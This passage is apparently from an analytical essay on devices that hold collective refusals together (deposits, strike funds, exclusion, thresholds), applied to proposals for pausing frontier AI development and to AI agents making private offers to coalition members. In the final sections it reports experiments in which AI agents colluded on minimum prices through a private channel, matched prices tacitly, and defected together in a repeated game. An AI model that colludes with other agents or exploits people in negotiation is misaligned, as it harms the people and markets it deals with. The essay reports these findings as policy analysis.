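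Unions use a gentler device, the strike fund. Members pay dues for years before a dispute, and the fund then pays those who strike. A member who crosses the picket line normally gives up strike pay, whether or not the strike succeeds. In the ten-person example, strike pay of 15 raises what a buyer must offer each recruit by 15, just as a larger deposit would. Strike pay also gives poor members money when they need it most.

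A deposit costs the group little if nobody defects, while strike pay of 15 each for ten people uses up 150 every round. An employer who knows how much is in the strike fund can wait for it to run out.

### Who keeps the money?

Gerber and Wichardt suggest that a neutral institution such as the World Bank hold the deposits. It would only have to resist demands for repayment, which is easier than collecting a fine from a sovereign state after the event. But the buyer would then have only one party to persuade. If the holder agrees to return five deposits of 120, the buyer no longer has to reimburse the defectors. A hostile government could pressure a bank in its own territory, so the group would want a holder beyond its opponent's reach.

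With the money already paid in, the group doesn't have to sue a defector, but the defector can sue to get it back. Courts in England and other common-law countries may refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, and may order the return of an unreasonably large deposit. A deposit set high enough to deter a rich buyer could easily look excessive beside the damage one member does by leaving. (Between competing companies, antitrust law may rule out the agreement itself.)

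American courts let unions fine members who work during a strike, but workers can avoid the fine by resigning from the union first. In *NLRB v. Allis-Chalmers* (1967), the US Supreme Court let a union fine members between $20 and $100 for crossing a picket line and sue them for the money. In *Pattern Makers' League v. NLRB* (1985), workers had resigned from their union during a strike and gone back to work, and the union fined each of them roughly what they had earned by doing so. The Court sided with the workers, although the union's rules forbade resigning during a strike. British law goes further and has long protected union members from discipline for refusing to strike.

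A deposit that members also forfeit by resigning would close this gap in theory, but a court might treat the forfeiture as the same fine.

### Would the others forgive a defector?

In *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, McEvoy (2013) says that a penalty works only if it is large enough to deter and people believe it will be imposed. Deposits are more believable than a threat to end the refusal, because the loyal members lose nothing by keeping a defector's money.

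The remaining members may still want to refund a defector's forfeited deposit if they need her to return. After four defections, six people are still refusing, and a seventh would restore the benefit of 100 for everyone. The six would gladly refund 120 to bring one defector back. If she expects this, the deposit won't deter her from leaving. The members can prevent such refunds by giving the deposit holder irrevocable instructions, or by having the holder pass forfeited money to a charity at once. The second option gives up the extra protection that comes from sharing the money among those who stay.

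### Catching a defector

Because members have already paid their deposits, Gerber and Wichardt would make them prove they did their share before getting the money back. This suits a visible act, such as closing a power station, but a member of a collective refusal has to prove that she did not do something. A government can show that it issued no permit, and a chip maker can open its shipping records to an auditor, but a writer cannot prove that nobody received a copy of a manuscript.

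If the holder catches half of defectors, a deposit of 120 deters people about as much as a certain loss of 60, and the buyer's price for five recruits falls from 500 to 200. If the holder catches one in six, the price is close to zero and even free-riding costs nothing on average. The buyer saves money when its recruits keep their deposits, so it has a reason to help them hide. It can still discourage the other members by announcing how many people have left, but not their names.

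A strict standard of proof creates the opposite risk, that loyal members will be penalized. If one in ten fails to satisfy the deposit holder, joining costs each loyal member 12 on average, which reduces their gain from the refusal from 80 to 68.

### A buyer who arrives early

The price of 500 applies only once all ten people have paid their deposits. Under Gerber and Wichardt's rule, the scheme stops if one person declines to pay, so a buyer who arrives before everyone has paid can block it as cheaply as it could block a pledge that needs all ten signatures. Larger deposits don't help, because the buyer approaches people who haven't paid yet.

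Requiring only seven deposits would make the scheme more expensive to block with plain offers, but not with conditional ones. It would also allow the kind of partial agreement that did badly in Cherry and McEvoy's experiment.

Collecting deposits early protects the group better. A union collects dues long before anyone knows which employer it will face or when, so no employer has an obvious moment to pay workers not to contribute. An association of writers or chip makers could similarly collect deposits as an ordinary condition of membership and apply them to any refusal its members later approve. A buyer who came too late to stop the deposits could still try to pay members to vote against a refusal.

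## Which devices have people used or proposed for refusing AI?

No group of states or AI companies has yet agreed to stop building more powerful AI, so the proposed devices are mostly in drafts and statements. The most detailed treaty draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, while another plan would start without either country.

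### Starting without the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, propose that middle powers form a coalition first. Middle powers here are countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in developing AI and have little influence over either. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would then control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.

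The penalties would grow as an outsider's research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. The treaty would fix in advance which step triggered which penalty. All members would act together, so an outsider would have to spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

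The threshold addresses the fear of acting alone, because no member has to confront a superpower while the group is still small. The United States and China also could not easily stop the group from reaching it by staying out. They produce roughly two-fifths of the world's output and have about a fifth of its people, so the other countries could meet both conditions more than twice over.

But the threshold counts only income and population, not control over the chips that AI developers need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the processors. A coalition could meet both conditions without the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. It could then deny developers some valuable customers but few of their supplies.

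The trade restrictions would discourage free-riding if the coalition were large enough, but a fifth of the world economy may be too little. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, where all countries are alike and outsiders retaliate, a country gains by joining only once more than half of the others have joined. The proposal's supporters expect membership to snowball until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would be isolated. They accept that this depends on timing, because a government that believes it is close to superintelligence may tolerate enormous losses for a chance at total victory.

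The plan is weakest against pressure on individual members. One reader objected that even if members agreed to share the cost of retaliation, the United States could still press them one at a time and make early defection attractive. American officials reportedly did something similar before the shipping vote of October 2025. Amadori, who helped write the proposal, called the objection a good point and said there had been no time to address it in the first version. Amadori suggested very heavy penalties for defecting, but thought governments would ultimately have to be deeply convinced of the danger, including that of permanent domination by a superpower.

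I think conviction helps less than that answer suggests. A government that dreads superintelligence has a strong reason to maintain a refusal that works, but much less reason to keep refusing once other members have abandoned the agreement.

The United States also has the means to apply such pressure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* describes a June 2026 export-control directive that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A similar order aimed at one country could give that country a strong reason to leave a coalition.

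In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the proposal honest about what success would take but impossible to win support for, with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Leicht also thinks that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but would ruin their economies by using it.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft therefore makes both countries founding members and aims for all other countries to join.

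Members would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is slightly less than it took to train some leading models of 2025. They would approve and monitor runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and restrict research that could make powerful AI cheaper to train. They would also keep every large cluster of AI chips in a monitored facility. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

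Article VI sets out who may receive chips and the equipment for making them:

| What a member wants to transfer | To another member | To a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the consent of both the United States and China | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and equipment | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation |

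The rule on equipment is strict even between members because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

Much like the ozone treaty's import ban, this exclusion is believable because a member that sold chips to an outsider would help create the danger it joined the treaty to prevent. Outsiders would also struggle to find another supplier. MIRI argues that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips. The exclusion would be weaker without China, which is developing its own supply chain.

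However, non-members could still rent computing power from data centres in member countries, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too.

The draft also rewards members by letting them keep and make AI chips under supervision, without fear that other members will act against them. MIRI adds that members could use the coalition's shared computing power, and that richer members could give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. A poor country could therefore gain something by joining, rather than only avoid exclusion.

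These measures address free-riding on the refusal itself, but members also have to monitor non-members. MIRI expects this burden to discourage countries from joining early, when there are few members to share it and many non-members to monitor. It proposes that the founders do most of the early work, but this gives small countries a reason to wait, because the burden is lighter for those who join later.

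The other problem is corporate lobbying. MIRI warns that AI companies outside the coalition could earn huge profits by continuing and would lobby their governments not to join. The draft can make staying out less attractive, but it cannot stop a company from offering a government enough to outweigh the disadvantages.

### Who would have to be in, and what happens to those who leave?

MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles mentions no minimum number of ratifications. The treaty instead depends on two named countries. Scher and colleagues think no AI agreement is viable without both, so neither can leave the work to the other. Either could also hold out for better terms, as Russia appears to have done over the Kyoto Protocol.

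Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries build trust by reaching the treaty in stages. They would first promise not to use AI to attack power grids and other vital systems. They would then set up secure lines of communication and notify each other of large training runs, before negotiating limits that each could check. A country that broke an early promise would lose relatively little, and the other would learn something about its reliability before risking more.

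A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council could then order extra monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and act by consensus, so as drafted, either country could block a surprise inspection and, apparently, a finding against itself.

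Article XII would also let a member act without the council's prior approval if it had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence. The member could use cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, launch military strikes. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured response, and the council would review it afterwards. Like a trade ban, this would let members punish a defector without giving up their own refusal. But the threat is much easier to believe against a small country than against a nuclear power. The draft's precedents include attacks on Iraq and Iran.

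The withdrawal terms come closest to a forfeitable deposit. A member could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It would remain subject to military and other action if it then tried to build superintelligence.

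A member's chips would be worth far more than any deposit in the experiments, but they would stay on its own territory until it chose to give them up. A government leaving to build superintelligence would want those chips more than ever. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

They also list stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could put their main data centres in third countries. Any of these would make the chips a deposit that a member loses by leaving, because other countries could stop it from using them without its cooperation. Each would also give a rival power over a member's economy, which may be why the draft does not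 include them.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. A less demanding plan followed in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A free-rider would have less to gain because the plan would slow development rather than stop it.

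### Anthropic's conditional pause

Companies have less power to punish one another than states do. In the most prominent example, Anthropic dropped a unilateral pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier policy, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

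Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix contains commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

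Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards.

The argument for dropping the pledge is reasonable if Anthropic's competitors would have carried on, though a pause by one leading company might have put some pressure on the others. Dropping it also suited Anthropic commercially, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

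In June, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* discussed the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors, and called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also promised research on ways for developers to check that others had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead.

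Anthropic's statement that it expected to pause if other developers did reduces the fear of pausing alone, but it is much looser than an assurance contract. Anthropic did not promise to pause, set a deadline or list the companies that would have to join. If every developer took the same position, each could wait for the others to stop first. An assurance contract would avoid this because it would depend only on the others signing, and would bind them all at the same moment.

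Free-riding is also a bigger problem here than in the ten-person example. An AI company that continues while its competitors pause can take their customers, so defecting becomes more attractive as more companies pause. Under its condition, Anthropic would not keep pausing while a close competitor raced ahead, but a conditional pause that ends when one company defects can leave every company developing AI again.

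In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology, published a letter with an unconditional appeal to all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. The institute's *Statement* (2026) says the letter "was not heeded." Most of the signers had no training run to stop, so their signatures gave a developer no assurance about what its competitors would do.

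### Could the companies legally agree?

A written agreement could provide that assurance, but it might be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, traces the problem to the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. In form, a pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

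Felstead applies this to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and the others would stop developing similar models. Work would resume once the models met set safety standards. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| How the pause works | Why a company would stop | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
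|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Its contract with the auditor | Easier to defend, but still works like a joint restriction |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | Its promise to competitors | High, because a court might condemn it outright |

The features that would help companies keep to a pause would also help to prove a legal case against it. A firm commitment, a duty to notify the other companies, a way of checking on them and a penalty for defecting are all evidence that the companies had an agreement and of what it required. A forfeitable deposit would presumably be evidence too. If the companies refused to deal with a competitor that kept training, they might also face a claim that they had organised a boycott.

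The companies could argue that a pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would make engineering dangerous. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Felstead allows that judges might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies, but no developer can count on that. A developer that did would risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal enforcement policy.

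The legal risk is uncertain, but it could discourage a company whose lawyers read the law this way. It also makes companies more afraid to sign first, because a company that signs may be sued even if the pause soon collapses.

Federal agencies could reduce the risk by explaining when they would weigh a pause on its merits. They have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, but new guidance would not bind the states. Felstead considers a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels the cleanest solution, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also provide an outside enforcer, so the companies would not need a self-enforcing agreement.

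### A pledge for researchers

Under a proposal of May 2026, AI researchers, rather than their employers, would pledge to stop working on more capable AI for at least *K* months. The pledge would take effect only if at least *N* people at each leading company signed. The proposal does not specify *K* or *N*. Its provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

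Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the companies. A survey would first ask researchers what would make them willing to sign.

The pledge is an assurance contract, so it addresses the fear of walking out alone. Requiring signers at every company also reassures people that competitors will slow down, but this requirement lets the staff of any one company block the whole pledge. If each of the seven companies had an 80% chance of reaching its required number of signers, independently of the others, all seven would reach it about 21% of the time.

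Like an ordinary assurance contract, the pledge does little to prevent free-riding. It has no penalty for signers who keep working, and employers could offer bonuses to people who do.

Several practical problems also remain:

- **Identity.** The website would have to confirm where signers work without exposing them to their employers. The proposal's author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address.
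- **Jobs and visas.** Researchers could be dismissed for walking out. Those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.
- **China.** Researchers at Chinese companies might face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. It is unclear whether Western researchers would sign if the pledge left those companies out.
- **Replacement.** One reader estimated that less cautious companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their staff too. The author also accepts that researchers may be losing their leverage.

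A count of signers may also fail to show whether the most important researchers have signed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. They also cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If that is right, a company could lose many researchers and still continue by paying the few essential ones to stay, since it would know who they are.

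In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter has no threshold and commits nobody to stop work, so signers cannot defect from it, and it does nothing to prevent free-riding or keep signers from being bought off.

The letter may still reduce fear, because a researcher considering a pledge can now see that many colleagues share the concern. It gives less evidence of how many would give up their pay. The May proposal argues that even an unfulfilled pledge would be stronger evidence of concern than a letter, since its signers would have agreed to bear a personal cost.

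### Publishers who made their own deals

News publishers have something AI companies have been willing to pay for, and separate deals have divided them. In the summer of 2023, according to press reports at the time, several large publishers discussed dealing with AI companies as a group. They included the New York Times, News Corp, Axel Springer and IAC, the owner of the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith. In August the New York Times decided not to join. The publishers then went their own ways:

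| Publisher | What it did |
|---|---|
| Axel Springer | Licensed its work to OpenAI in December 2023 |
| New York Times | Sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, then licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025 |
| Dotdash Meredith | Licensed its work to OpenAI in May 2024, reportedly for at least $16 million a year |
| News Corp | Licensed its work to OpenAI in May 2024, reportedly for more than $250 million over five years |

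These publishers had little opportunity to free-ride, because a licence pays only the publisher that signs it. Private offers were a more serious problem, and fear may have made it worse, since AI companies could buy enough news from competitors while a publisher held out. The talks had not produced a binding threshold or a deposit that could have reduced either problem.

American publishers also faced the antitrust problem. A bill that would have let them bargain jointly with large technology platforms failed in Congress in 2022.

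The reported payments were substantial, whereas Dal Bó describes a buyer capturing a group for almost nothing. Nobody knows whether the publishers would have earned more by negotiating together. But the largest publishers had the archives that AI companies most wanted, and once they licensed those archives separately, smaller publishers had less bargaining power.

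## Which devices would withstand private offers from AI agents?

The archives that AI companies licensed from big publishers were worth millions, enough to justify negotiating each deal separately. A single illustrator or forum user is rarely worth a human negotiator's time. If AI agents negotiate instead, approaching one more person costs very little, so members of a large coalition can no longer assume that they won't receive private offers.

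The gains and losses from accepting an offer are calculated the same way whether it comes from an AI agent or a person. But some of the protection in the earlier examples comes from practical obstacles that AI agents could remove, and some comes from the need to trust whoever makes the offer, and an AI agent may struggle to earn that trust.

### What an AI buyer could do

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automated procurement can let a firm bargain with suppliers it could not afford to negotiate with one by one. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to dramatically reduce the cost of making deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week without consulting them, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

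Agents can also reach strangers through RentAHuman, a platform where agents can hire people, which now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes how a program can search the profiles by skill, location and rate, then book someone.

These are examples of ordinary trade and odd jobs, so it is an inference that an agent could use the same tools to buy people out of a refusal. The people it approached might not realise what they were selling. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason.

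A buyer that knows each member's price can also pay less. Suppose the four members who are easiest to win over would leave for 20, 40, 60 and 80. A buyer that posts one offer for everybody has to pay each of the four 80, or 320 in total, while one that knows their prices pays only 200.

The evidence that agents can estimate such prices is still weak. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted briefly with an AI about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded books for them. The agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the employee's own ranking on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Missing information about people limited the results more than poor trading did. A developer whose chatbot has discussed a member's rent and career with her for a year would know much more about her, but would still have to turn that knowledge into an accurate price.

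Members might use their own agents to negotiate, but a member with a weaker agent might accept too little to break the refusal and never notice. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic compared its strongest model at the time with its smallest. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair, and telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

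Agents that run on the same model may also defect together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on a repeated game in which each player can gain by betraying the others. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Conditional offers work by getting several people to leave at once, so a coalition whose members all rely on one model could be an easy target.

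To make conditional offers, the buyer needs payments that depend on what other people do. The hiring platform already holds money in escrow, but releases it based only on whether the worker finishes a task. Payment arrives in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. A program could easily make payment also depend on how many others had defected, but it would need reliable information about them.

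Listings on the platform show how a buyer might get that information. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined the proof that 779 listings requested from workers. About 37% requested a photo, 31% proof of identity, and 19% work or evidence on several separate occasions. The study did not cover what workers supplied, and more than half of the listings had already been cancelled. Still, a buyer who wanted repeated proof that someone had stopped refusing would be making a fairly familiar kind of request.

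Finally, an AI agent might replace what the other members withhold from a defector, by doing some of their work itself or finding her new customers. This is the least documented of the four advantages. It would vary a great deal between industries, since an agent can translate a defector's documents but cannot make her a chip.

### What favours the members

A conditional offer relies on a large promise that the buyer expects never to keep, such as the payment of 81 to a decisive defector. If an AI agent makes this promise on its own account, it is unclear who would owe the money. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that both the AI and its human user might count as "agents" under agency law. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist.

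Dal Bó assumed that a buyer would keep its promises in order to protect its reputation over many deals. Anthropic observes that AI agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose".

Doubts about payment give the members limited protection. A member who sees only a one-in-four chance of getting the money needs a promise of just over 320 instead of 80, but raising the promise costs the buyer nothing because the buyer doesn't expect to pay.

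Escrow could remove the doubt altogether. With five recruits among the ten people, the most the buyer could owe is 324, if exactly four of them defected. It could place that sum with an intermediary in advance and recover nearly all of it once all five had defected. Members might be safer if platforms and banks refused to hold money for such contracts than if courts declined to enforce an AI's promises. An agent working for a company can get around the courts' refusal by having the company sign.

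Competition between AI buyers might also protect a refusal, because developers who want the same archive may bid up the price of defecting. But if ending the refusal would help them all, each would rather another developer paid for it. The developers then have their own free-rider problem, though conditional offers largely solve it by leaving them almost nothing to pay.

AI buyers might also avoid bidding against one another. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each sold the same product and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. The experiment did not test buyers, who would face a similar problem in keeping their offers down.

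Such collusion can break down when one seller stops using an AI agent. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models sellers whose agents keep prices high by threatening to retaliate. If a seller who was making no more than the median profit starts setting prices by hand, using a simple method that learns from past results, the average price in a market of ten sellers falls to at most a third of the maximum. But if the other sellers' agents can adapt to that seller, prices can stay high however many sellers there are.

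AI can also help members catch defectors. YeckehZaare collected 981 listings from pages that required no login, so a coalition could search such markets for offers aimed at its members, though it would miss offers sent in private messages. Better detection is most useful when members have something to forfeit. With deposits of 120, raising the chance of catching a defector from 50% to 90% raises the total a buyer must pay to recruit five members from 200 to 440.

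### Would people deal with an AI?

People might refuse an AI agent's offer, or demand more from it than from a person. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tests how people treat a fellow bargainer they believe is an AI.

Groups of three players divided 12 points. Any two could complete a deal by agreeing on a split for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost its value steadily over two minutes, so haggling cost everyone money. The same three people played ten rounds, and one round chosen at random determined each player's bonus.

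Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI. In fact, all 2,234 players in the results were human, and they did not know their own labels. In groups that contained both labels, the results were:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |
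| Average opening offer from a human-labelled player who faced one of each | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Worse terms within deals accounted for 71% of the gap, and exclusion from deals accounted for the rest. The gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds. It was £0.16 when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.15 when they described it as acting for a person, though the results are also consistent with a small difference between these two conditions.

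An AI buyer may therefore have to offer more than a human buyer would. But players still included a supposed AI in more than four-fifths of rounds, so they were mostly demanding better terms rather than refusing to deal.

The experiment also only loosely resembles a private offer from an AI agent, because no real AI took part and players labelled as AI divided a shared pot instead of spending their own money to break up a coalition. All the participants came from one online panel in the United States. About 31% of those who joined a group are missing from the results, and the published counts do not show whether the dropout rate varied by label.

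If people do dislike selling to an AI, the dislike works like a small deposit, because a defector feels it whatever the others do. Suppose it is equivalent to a loss of 30 for each of the ten people. Defecting saves each person 20, so the buyer would need to pay five recruits just over 10 each, or about 50 in total. A buyer could often avoid even that payment by having a person make the offer.

### Each device against the same offers

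Suppose a buyer wants to be certain that fewer than seven of the ten people refuse. It can offer the same amount to anyone who doesn't refuse (a uniform offer, like the German retailer's notice), make targeted offers to chosen people, or make conditional offers.

The table shows what each device would cost and whether it deals with the other two causes of failure, fear and free-riding. The deposit is 120, and exclusion costs an outsider 15 for each person refusing.

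| Device | Removes fear? | Stops free-riding? | Uniform offer | Targeted offers | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 800 | 320 | Almost nothing |
| Entry threshold of seven | Yes | No | 800 | 320 | Almost nothing |
| Entry threshold of ten | Yes | Until the refusal starts | 800 | 80 | Almost nothing |
| Assurance contract for ten, with a bonus of 5 | Yes | Until the refusal starts | 800 | 80 | 12 |
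| Exclusion of outsiders | Partly | Yes | 1,700 | 680 | Almost nothing |
| Deposits from all ten | Yes, if refunded when anyone declines to pay | Yes | 2,000 | 800 | 500 |

For the two thresholds and the assurance contract, these are the costs of preventing the refusal from starting. Once it has started, these devices provide no more protection than the first row.

A uniform offer costs the buyer the most in every row. It also harms the members least, because each receives at least the 80 they would have got by refusing.

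Exclusion more than doubles the price of targeted offers. A member whose departure ends the refusal gives up 80 and loses another 90 because the six people still refusing stop doing business with her. The buyer must therefore be ready to pay four people 170 each. If the six would resume business with her once the refusal failed, about 380 in total would be enough.

An AI buyer would also pay less if it could replace the lost business cheaply. If each excluding member's business had been worth 15 to the member who lost it, and the buyer could replace it for 3, targeted offers would cost 392 instead of 680.

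Against conditional offers, exclusion loses its force because it depends on other people continuing to refuse. The buyer can promise each of the ten slightly more than she would lose by leaving:

| If this many others are still refusing | Leaving costs her | The buyer promises her |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 115 | 116 |
| 8 | 100 | 101 |
| 7 | 85 | 86 |
| 6 | 170 | 171 |
| 5 | 55 | 56 |
| 0 | Nothing; she saves 20 | 1 |

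If the buyer makes similar promises for the cases in between, each member does better by leaving, whatever she expects the others to do. All ten therefore leave, nobody remains to exclude anyone, and the buyer owes 10 in total.

Exclusion forces the buyer to recruit eight people instead of five. If the buyer recruited only seven, the remaining three could keep refusing, each to avoid being excluded by the other two, whereas two people would give up. Three extra contracts might deter a human negotiator, but they would be little work for an AI agent.

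A defector loses a deposit, by contrast, even if everybody else leaves too, so the buyer still has to pay about 500 however it words the contracts. AI agents could make the contracts cheaper to write, but they could not remove this minimum unless they also persuaded the deposit holder to return the money or helped the defectors hide.

### Combining the devices

A coalition can use a threshold to start the refusal, deposits to keep members in, and exclusion to punish anyone who leaves. In each of these combinations, all ten people end up refusing if no buyer interferes.

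| Combination | Targeted offers before the start | Conditional offers before the start | Targeted offers after the start | Conditional offers after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of seven, with exclusion | 380 | Almost nothing | 680 | Almost nothing |
| Threshold of ten, with deposits | 80 | Almost nothing | 800 | 500 |
| Threshold of seven, with deposits and exclusion | 380 | Almost nothing | 1,160 | 875 |

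Exclusion makes the lower threshold workable because it brings in the three people who would otherwise free-ride without paying a deposit. The coalition then no longer has to let a single person block it.

Deposits in turn make exclusion more effective. The five members the buyer has not recruited would lose their deposits if they stopped refusing, so they keep refusing and can still exclude the five who left. Each recruit now loses 75 in business as well as the deposit, so the price of conditional offers rises from 500 to 875.

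That extra protection may not last. The coalition should return loyal members' deposits as soon as the refusal collapses, but once it does, those members no longer have a material reason to keep excluding anyone. If defectors expect this, the price falls back towards 500.

No combination of devices in the table protects the sign-up period, because deposits and exclusion take effect only once enough people have joined. Limiting sign-up to a day or two might once have caught a buyer unprepared, but AI agents could send personal offers within minutes.

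Keeping signatures secret may help more, since members can hide whether they have signed but cannot easily hide whether they are refusing. Suppose an intermediary collects the signatures, issues no receipts, and announces only whether at least seven of the ten members signed. The buyer then cannot base payments on whether each member signed. By Dal Bó's reasoning about secret votes, the buyer would have to fully compensate four members, at a cost of 320 if there is no exclusion.

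The intermediary should not publish the number of signatures either. Dal Bó found that a buyer who sees only the total can still design offers that cost almost nothing, although these offers are complicated, must be public and can fail if people choose at random. But a running count probably helped McEvoy and colleagues' laboratory groups get everyone to join. A coalition may therefore have to choose between reassuring its members and hiding the count from a buyer.

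Collecting deposits well in advance, as a union collects dues, avoids some of this difficulty, but strangers who have just discovered a common grievance cannot do that.

### When should members accept an offer?

The strongest devices can also trap people in a bad decision. Suppose the ten discover that a successful refusal is worth only 10 to each of them, not 100. They now lose 10 each by refusing. With deposits of 120, each will still refuse, because anyone who left alone would lose the deposit and save only 20.

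The buyer's offer may also be valuable. In *Project Deal*, 46% of the participants Anthropic asked said they would pay for an agent to trade for them. Writers who withhold their work to obtain a licence fee should presumably accept a good fee when a buyer offers one, and a coalition that stopped them would defeat its own purpose.

One test is whether the buyer could compensate everyone and still gain. If all ten members refuse and the refusal holds, they gain 800 in total. A buyer that gains 1,000 from ending the refusal could pay each member 90 and keep 100, leaving everyone better off. A buyer that gains only 50 could not compensate them all, but it can still profit by spending 10 on conditional offers. Dal Bó proves that such a buyer will win however small its gain and however large the members' losses. The members' acceptance is therefore weak evidence that they should have accepted.

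It is also not enough for each member to be satisfied with her own deal. Hila (2026) similarly argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that relying on AI can be sensible for each user but can lower standards of knowledge for everyone. Hila thinks shared norms could reduce the damage.

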